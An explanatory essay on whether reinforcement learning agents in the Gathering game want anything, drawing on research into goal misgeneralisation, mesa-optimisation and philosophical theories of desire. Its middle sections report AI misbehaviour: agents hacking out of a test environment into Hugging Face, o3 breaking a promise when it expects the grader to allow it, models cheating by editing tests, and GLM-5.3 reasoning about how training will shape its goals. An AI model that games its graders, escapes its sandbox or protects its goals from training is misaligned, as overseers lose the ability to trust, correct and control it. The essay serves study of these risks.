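If the beam stopped removing rivals, an agent with learning switched on would adapt, but only through new experience. In the worked example, the target for firing would drop to 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and four corrections at η = 0.1 would bring the estimate for firing below the apple's. In practice, adapting would take longer because the store would still be full of shots that had removed rivals.

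The comparison with animals is imperfect. Dolan and Dayan report that behaviour usually starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with long practice. In one experiment they describe, people with little training responded when a reward was devalued, while people with extensive training did not. The Gathering agent never has a goal-directed stage. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) also leaves open whether, and when, this kind of learning drives animal behaviour. Calling the agent's behaviour a "habit" therefore compares it with one theory of animal learning, and the agent may resemble an actual rat less closely.

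A planning agent instead uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to, and compares the possible futures before it moves. In the scarce-apple example, it would predict that one more hit will remove the rival, add up the apples it could then collect, and compare that total with what it would get by taking the nearby apple. With the same numbers, it would fire the same shot. But if its model predicted that the beam would now do no harm, or that apples were now worthless, it could change its choice on the next move.

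*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent human player of the Atari game Frostbite, unlike a deep Q-network, could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning. It argues that this ability is hard to explain without planning.

The difference between a planner and a Q-learning agent affects what can be said about an agent's reasons. "It fired so that it could have the apples to itself" describes part of a planner's calculation. The Q-learning agent fires because the apples that followed earlier shots raised its estimate of the value of firing. It does not work out, when it fires, that removing the rival will bring it more apples. The quoted sentence fairly describes how the Q-learning agent's behaviour developed, but is misleading about what the agent computes. Whether such an agent could still want the apples depends on what wanting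 requires.

Planning can also take place before the game begins. The language models in Gallego's study wrote programs to play a ten-player version of Gathering and revised them after seeing the results. They had ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam, so they did not have to discover by trial and error how to hit a rival. The best programs collected 4.59 apples per step across all ten players, compared with 0.77 for a simple Q-learning agent and 1.29 for a hand-written program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired. The programs could read the whole map, so the gap does not measure the value of planning alone.

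Researchers call Q-learning "model-free" because its designers don't build in a model of the world, but a network may develop something like one in training. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would later push the boxes. The researchers saw the agent abandon routes that would not work, and they could steer its actions by altering the plans inside the network.

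The Sokoban network had a memory and made three passes of computation before every move. Foresight also matters in Sokoban, because one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The Gathering network has no memory and makes a single pass through two small layers, so it has far less capacity to search through possible futures. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide range of goals competently must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy, but a Gathering agent trains for only one task, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to plan. It very probably does not, though only an inspection like the one done on the Sokoban network could rule planning out, and Leibo and colleagues report none.

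## When a learned goal differs from the specified reward

A trained Gathering agent contains only its network's weights, not a copy of the rule that rewards it for apples. Training arrived at those weights because the moves they produced scored well on the maps the agent played. It could have arrived at other weights that scored equally well on those maps but led to quite different moves elsewhere. The designers can therefore read the reward from the code, but they still have to find out the learned goal, meaning the outcome that the trained agent's behaviour is organised to bring about.

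*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example similar to Gathering. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. If the designers then paint the doors blue and add some red objects, an agent that learned to reach doors still goes to the door, while an agent that learned to reach red things goes to the red objects.

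*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's adjustable numbers both do well in the training situations but act differently in new ones. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, including the network's starting numbers, and partly on which solutions that kind of network learns most easily.

### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

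Designers can write a reward that does not express what they meant, which researchers call goal misspecification. Colville retells the best-known case in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, which let it outscore human players without finishing the race.

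A case from 2026 looks more like aggression. To complete a task during cybersecurity testing, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Colville writes that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

A designer could easily build the same failure into Gathering. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose a designer wants an agent to bring in a good harvest, believes that driving off the rival will help, and adds 2 points for every hit. In the earlier example with plentiful apples, this bonus raises the value of the decisive shot from 19.8 to 21.8, above the apple's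 20.8, even before counting any later bonuses. The agent therefore learns to fire when it is surrounded by apples, because it is correctly following a reward function that contains the designer's mistake.

Leibo and colleagues wanted to see whether conflict would arise in Gathering, so their reward was not misspecified. The same reward would have been misspecified if the designer had wanted both players to collect plenty of apples.

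An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation, where the AI learns a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. A system can have both a misspecified reward and a misgeneralised goal.

Shah and colleagues built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which an agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone. The agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 when a monster runs into it. Shields bring no points, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

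The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this agent kept collecting shields. Over 100 test episodes, it picked up more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It had eaten apples in training and never earned a point for a shield, so it had the information it needed to tell their rewards apart. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those first 25 steps.

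The agent's behaviour fell somewhere between "prefer shields always" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", so a learned goal can be partly right. Longer training episodes fixed the problem. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with trained networks that are themselves optimisers. They distinguish what a system is optimised *to do* from what it optimises *for*, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for something that would, but the cap itself does no searching. An optimiser, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a network does this depends on its internal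 structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. The network it finds may sometimes run a search too, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The objective used in training is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The objective the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training found that produced good results.

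This creates two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intended, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a network pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Their example is evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced humans, who can plan and may plan not to have children, though they warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny.

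"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that a deep Q-network could in principle learn to plan if it were expressive enough. Gathering's agents are tiny deep Q-networks that very probably don't plan and so have no mesa-objective. They do have what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. This is much weaker, since even a bottle cap arguably has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing an objective to a Gathering agent is informative only if it helps to predict what the agent will do in new situations.

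### Coins, bad guides and vanishing trees

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, so the reward was correct. In training the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of collecting it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their description of such an agent, which "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal".

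Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that covers any kind of machine learning. A model shows goal misgeneralisation in a new setting if it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. A model counts as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. The definition draws on the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one, so an agent far simpler than Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers can meet the definition.

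One experiment by Shah and colleagues used an agent that other researchers had built. The agent moved around a 3D world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order also visited the spheres, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah's team then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have finished with 0 or 1.

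When the researchers instead turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer acting competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters. Better predictions should help a planning agent that acts clumsily because it predicts the world badly, but they may make things worse if the agent has learned a biased idea of what is rewarding, because it will plan more competently for the wrong thing. Similarly, a Gathering agent that had learned to remove rivals for no benefit would do more damage if it aimed more accurately.

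Agents can also create the new situation themselves. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more reward, so the goals "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fitted its training equally well. Once it was good enough to clear the map, it did so, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to stop chopping when few trees were left. Perolat and colleagues' agents had stripped their orchard in much the same way.

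The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before calculating a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

These experiments don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues designed several of their settings to produce it, though they describe the agent that followed its guide as a case they found "in the wild".

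### Whether agents seek their reward

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that successful reinforcement learning agents generally do not seek reward itself, although the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward suggests that they do. On this account, reward shapes an agent by strengthening some of its tendencies over others.

Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot would be a reward optimiser if it preferred getting the button pressed to getting the rubbish into the bin.

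Turner argues that when the robot bins some rubbish, the reward strengthens the processes that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those processes concerned the button, the reward does not create an interest in the button. If the robot happened to work in a blue room, nobody would expect it to start binning rubbish for the sake of blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect an early interest in reward.

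Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward, because training selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the robot's goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution also selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care mainly about that.

Theorems also guarantee that some learning methods will end up with a policy that maximises reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, people's brains could force them to cross the world to get the most rewarding drug.

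In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan. Byrnes pictures such a system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires to match the reward. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire but the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon makes that outcome less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Together they form a system that maximises reward, but the agent, which makes the plans, pursues its desires, which may be for food or friendship.

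Like the corrections in Q-learning, the demon's edits stop once prediction and reward match. Byrnes uses this to explain why an agent might not come to desire reward itself. For example, a child learns that eating sweets brings a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict that reward too. But the desire for sweets already predicts it, so the demon has no error to correct, and a desire for the brain signals need not form. A desire for reward could still form if the agent was thinking about reward when an unexpected one arrived, but Byrnes expects it to be weak and to compete with other desires.

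The misleading-guide experiment fits this description well. The agent received its past rewards as an input, but it still followed the bot instead of changing its behaviour to earn more reward.

Turner's essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, so it doesn't quite fit Gathering, where the agents use Q-learning. A Q-learning agent chooses by its estimates of future reward, so in one sense reward guides every choice. But in Gathering the agent makes these estimates only from the picture of the map. It has no way to represent the reward separately from the apples, so it cannot prefer the reward to the apples.

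Turner admitted not having analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model's training text already includes discussion of rewards, tests and graders, so the model may produce thoughts about them that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

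### Language models and their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models can come to pursue their reward. AI companies train a model on many kinds of task, each scored by an automated grader. Working out what the grader will accept helps on almost all of these tasks, so training may strengthen it as a general strategy. More varied training fixed the shield-collecting agent, but it may not help here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will accept can score as well as one that does what its developers intended.

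To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

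One test of this used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
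|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, and it broke its promise.

Højmark and colleagues also tested matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the copies using

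Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln[R / (1 − R)]

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and another authority prefers the alternative, and R₂ is how often it uses the style when their preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference more than the other authority's. The logit keeps changes near 0 or 100 per cent from looking too small. Applying the same formula to the promise-breaking figures gives a Δ of about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one.

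Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, Δ rose during training when the researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. It changed comparatively little when they set any two of the other three against each other. Training therefore seems to have increased the influence of the grader in particular, not of authorities in general.

The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15.

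Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied the wider effects of such cheating in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike their training prompts. A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions allow or request the exploit, so the model is no longer rewarded for going against them.

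Models can also pay more attention to graders when little cheating is going on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The model also reasoned explicitly about reward more often and searched its environment for a grader more often. Yet successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare, and the researchers found no misaligned behaviour when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study.

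This evidence doesn't establish whether the models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the two may be hard to tell apart. In one example that comes close to Turner's test, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones and decided to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases.

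The rise during training also comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Evidence from another model suggests that the reasoning about graders affects what models do. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

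A model that can think about its grader may also think about how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasoned unprompted that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. This was rare, occurring in about one or two per thousand runs according to *Misaligned!*, an October 2026 post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

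In the published examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted it to have. This resembles Turner's prediction that an intelligent rubbish-collecting robot would not press the reward button, because doing so would eventually make it stop caring about rubbish. But Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning developed from elaborate reward-seeking during training. If they are right, training that begins by strengthening attention to reward can also lead a model to protect other goals. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve those goals by behaving well in training.

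### Three goals that fit the shots in Gathering

Gathering agents cannot think about graders or training, so the uncertainty about them is simpler. An agent that learned to fire when apples were scarce might have learned any of these policies:

- *Get apples.* Fire when removing the rival will bring more apples than it costs.
- *Remove rivals.* Fire at the rival whenever possible, and otherwise collect apples.
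- *Fire at red.* Fire at anything red in the line of fire, and otherwise collect apples.

Each policy includes collecting apples because training would eliminate an agent that only attacked. Such an agent would stand idle during its rival's time-outs and score nothing.

In the earlier worked example with scarce apples, all three policies fire the decisive shot and earn the same. In the example with plentiful apples, only the first policy takes the apple, and the other two lose a point by firing. But an agent trained only on maps with scarce apples has never lost points that way.

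| Situation | Get apples | Remove rivals | Fire at red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples, rival in line | fires | fires | fires |
| Plentiful apples, rival in line | takes the apple | fires | fires |
| Scarce apples, harmless red object in line | takes the apple | takes the apple | fires |

Real training is less uniform than this. Even on a scarce map, an agent sometimes has several apples close by, and firing then delays collecting them. The shield-collecting agent had similar clues in its training and only partly learned from them, so a Gathering agent might also end up between these policies.

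It is hard to say which one training would favour. Firing at red requires detecting only a colour and a direction, which might suit such a small network. But the apples are also in the image the network receives, and the learning procedure corrects the network whenever its estimate of a shot's value is wrong. With enough variation in training, even a small network could learn to fire less when the image contains more green.

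Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each level of scarcity, so their main result does not distinguish between the three possibilities. The agents trained on maps with few apples might fire just as often on a map full of them.

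## What it takes for a machine to want something

Whether a Gathering agent wants apples depends partly on what wanting is. Philosophers have worked out several accounts, and the differences between them are easiest to see with three machines in the same game:

- The *turret* follows a rule that a programmer wrote, which is to fire at anything that comes near. It never learns.
- The *Gathering agent* learned to play where apples were scarce, and it takes whichever action its network scores highest.
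- The *planner* has learned from experience how the game works and what brings reward. Before it moves, it predicts where each course of action would lead and chooses the one that promises the most reward.

When a rival comes close on a nearly bare map, all three may fire.

### Predicting a machine by its wants

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to desire, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts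 a wide variety of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

The method works on the Gathering agent. Someone who knows the game, but none of the roughly 34,000 numbers in the network, can predict that an agent alone on the map with an apple three squares ahead will walk to it. An engineer could get the same answer by running the network, but Dennett argues that talk of wants does more than make up for ignorance. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would still miss something real if they did not see that many different finger movements and sounds would all have counted as ordering the same 500 shares. Similarly, many networks with different numbers go after apples, and a list of the numbers does not show what these networks have in common.

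In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers it legitimate to say that a machine wants something when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The statement is useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy argues that it can be useful even when the program's complete code is available, because the program's state at a given moment may be hidden, a simulation may be far too slow, and a statement about goals can cover more cases than any finite number of simulations.

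McCarthy applied this even to a thermostat, attributing to it three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He granted that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat, and he made the claim partly to provoke. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle ridicules it as his favourite of the "exaggerated claims" made for computers. The serious objection behind the ridicule is that finding beliefs and desires in a machine tells us very little if even a thermostat has them.

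Dennett agrees that some limit is needed. Saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world doesn't help us predict anything, since everyone already knew that it would stay put. The thermostat is a borderline case. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so little about the device makes its "beliefs" beliefs about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, it would be much harder to fit to any other job, and its beliefs would become more definite.

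The Gathering agent falls somewhere between the two. Its network could not run a heating system, because it needs a picture of a map as input and its output is a choice of eight moves. But the designers chose to call the green squares apples, and the same network would work if the squares stood for coins, or for mines that the player had to clear. On Dennett's account, the agent at most wants something like reaching green squares.

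Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter limit that would exclude thermostats. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, there is no need to mention a desire for food. Wants become a legitimate explanation when an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and the only thing these episodes share is that food was available. Bennett calls this the unity condition.

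The turret clearly fails the condition. The Gathering agent does better, since it steps in different directions, turns and waits depending on where the apples are, and the main thing these moves have in common is that they lead to apples. A sceptic could answer that "move towards the nearest green" covers most of them, and Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree. If the agent learned to fire in order to get apples, its shots belong with the rest of its apple-gathering. But if it learned to fire at anything red, its shots are triggered in much the same way as the turret's, and the agent combines a want for apples with a reflex.

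### Wanting as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that it is a disposition to act. In the theory's simplest form, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about. The theory builds on the obvious link between wanting a thing and trying to get it. It also allows for desires that nobody acts on, as when a person craves a mango but can't be bothered to go to the shop.

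All three machines have desires on this simple version, including the turret, which is disposed to fire. But this version counts too many dispositions as desires. People who stutter are disposed to stutter, but they don't thereby desire to. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells another counterexample, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and most people would not say that he wants the radios on. The turret likewise gets no pleasure from firing and can give no reason for it.

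In a more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. The turret no longer qualifies, because it has no beliefs about what its shots achieve. The planner fits well, because its predictions function as beliefs and the reward it assigns to outcomes functions as desire. A change in either can change what it does.

The Gathering agent is harder to classify. In the earlier example with scarce apples, training brought its score for the decisive shot close to 6.44. This score resembles both a belief and a desire. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to fit them. Training corrects the score to match the rewards that follow, as if it were a belief, and the agent acts on the score as if it were a desire. Philosophers call states that might combine the two "besires", and they dispute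 whether any exist. The score is not a belief that the shot will remove the rival, or that apples will follow. If the careful version requires a separate belief about how to get apples, the agent doesn't have one.

Even this version may count some states as desires that aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves make that serve more likely. The player is disposed to do what will cause the fault but doesn't desire it. One repair is to require that a desire have the *function* of producing the action, which the player's worry lacks. That raises the question of where a machine's functions could come from.

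### Wanting as treating something as a reward

In Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. Pober repeats their example of Juan, a beginner who steps back at the right moment in a dance and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a signal that makes the step more likely next time, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as approval.

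Arpaly and Schroeder look for whatever in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire, and they conclude that it is the reward system, which works through the chemical dopamine. Their argument resembles the discovery that water is H₂O, since people knew water by its familiar properties before chemists found out what it was. Radioman is not a counterexample to their theory, because a disposition to turn on radios is not enough to make a working radio a reward.

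The theory has the strange consequence that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being motivated to do anything about the weather, provided it learned in the right way. The theory's defenders can answer that feeling and action are the usual effects of desire rather than desire itself.

Schroeder's theory describes the brain in terms of reinforcement learning, but it does not apply easily to Gathering. If the agent desires anything for its own sake, it is apples, because an apple triggers learning directly and a hit does not. However, Schroeder's formulation requires the organism to use its own representations to drive the learning, and in Gathering the game's code supplies the reward. Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, points to the same contrast between machines and animals. Researchers supply a machine's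 reward from outside, whereas an animal's own brain must turn the taste of an apple into a reward.

Whether the agent desires apples therefore depends on what counts as the agent. It does if the agent includes the reward code and the learning procedure, but if the agent is only the trained network, nothing in it treats apples as a reward. It also follows that researchers could end the agent's desire by switching off learning, even though the agent would go on making the same moves. Anyone who thinks desires explain behaviour will find that hard to accept.

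Two revisions of the theory avoid this result by explaining desire in terms of the reward a creature expects. Pober describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought, but tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desire depended only on what is rewarding once received, Marge would have desired frog legs all along. Pober instead identifies desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding.

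Haas proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute reward or expected value to it. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has expected value because it leads to the coffee. Tagging is similar for the Gathering agent. A hit brings a reward of 0, but the decisive shot in the worked example had an expected value of 6.44. On this account, the agent wants to tag its rival as a means to reward, and it still wants to after learning stops because the trained network continues to calculate these values.

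Haas also suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to replace desire with reward and expected value. That would leave little to dispute about what an agent wants in Gathering, since the rewards are in the code and the network estimates expected value at every step. But many people who ask whether a machine wants something are asking whether it cares about the outcome, and the rewards and estimates don't show whether it does.

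### Learning what an action is good for

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) asks a more basic question, which is what makes something an agent with goals. He builds on a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who defines an action as behaviour that thought controls. For example, a bird might learn to peck at red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state partly *because* the state goes with red pellets. Dretske says that the state then counts as a thought about pellets and the pecking as an action. A thermostat doesn't act in this sense, because its builder made the connection between temperature and heating, and the turret doesn't either, for the same reason.

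Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity inside it, and it learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs because the pattern correlates with pandas. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything.

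During training, AlexNet received the correct answer after each image, and its own answer had no influence on which image came next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions partly determine the situation it faces next. To do well over a whole episode, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available.

Butlin turns this difference into a criterion with two parts. An entity is an agent if and only if:

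1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, through a process in which learning plays a part.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. It draws on information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes.

Gathering's learning method came from the Atari-playing network that Butlin uses as a main example of a system that qualifies. The decisive shot in Gathering fits the criterion very well, because the agent learned to fire it by getting apples afterwards.

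Several other cases show how the two parts work together:

| System | An agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot programmed to walk efficiently through one maze | No | Its steps serve a later result, but it did not learn them |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| A planner whose programmers supplied its model of the world | No | It plans without having learned |
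| A reinforcement learner with learning switched off | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | No | Its own training was not sensitive to what the moves were for |

The last two rows show that agency, in Butlin's account, depends on a machine's history. A Gathering agent and a copy trained on its recorded moves could fire the same shots at the same moments, but only the original would be an agent. This is the part of the account most open to objection, because it means that how a machine works now cannot settle whether it has goals, a consequence Butlin accepts. It would be hard to distinguish the Atari network from AlexNet by looking only at the moment of action, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

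The account also proposes where a machine's functions come from. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts persisted through natural selection by doing so. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, argues that learning from feedback can give rise to functions in a similar way. Hearts and image classifiers have functions but no goals, because a system has a goal only if its outputs can be explained by how they tend to increase reward over an episode.

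A goal in Butlin's sense differs from the learned goal that researchers infer from behaviour in new situations. Suppose training on maps with few apples produced an agent that fires at anything red. By Butlin's account, its goal would still seem to be more reward, and on a map full of apples it would be failing to achieve that goal. Butlin cautions that an agent can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind the way a person might, and that habits can count.

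Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The planner represents the fact that a shot will leave more apples for it, and fires on that basis. The Gathering agent represents no such fact, so it is an agent only in the minimal sense. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher threshold for agency itself. It treats the ability to model what would follow from different actions as the essential property of an agent, which would include the planner and very probably exclude the Gathering agent.

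In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung argues that even the planner falls short of acting for reasons. The human brain calculates outcomes when it controls movements, but people can neither notice these calculations nor reflect on them, and Dung thinks that counting them as reasons would make the notion too broad. For Dung, reasons have to be beliefs of the whole system, and the system may also need to be able to reflect on them and approve or reject them. A program that only searches through possible futures does not have reasons in this sense.

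Dung prefers to rate systems on five dimensions of agency rather than divide them into agents and non-agents. The Gathering agent pursues goals in the minimal sense that ascribing goals to it helps predict its behaviour. It has some autonomy, because it acts without prompting and learned its behaviour. It has little effect on the world, because it acts only within a game. It does not act for reasons, and its planning is of the lowest grade, which is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.

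### Feeling, and having something at stake

None of these accounts requires the agent to feel anything, so some philosophers think they leave out the main point. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. The philosopher Galen Strawson defends this with imaginary creatures that cannot act but can be pleased or displeased. They seem to want the things that would please them, so desire cannot be a disposition to act. Critics reply that pleasure normally comes from getting what one wants, and that a cause must be different from its effect.

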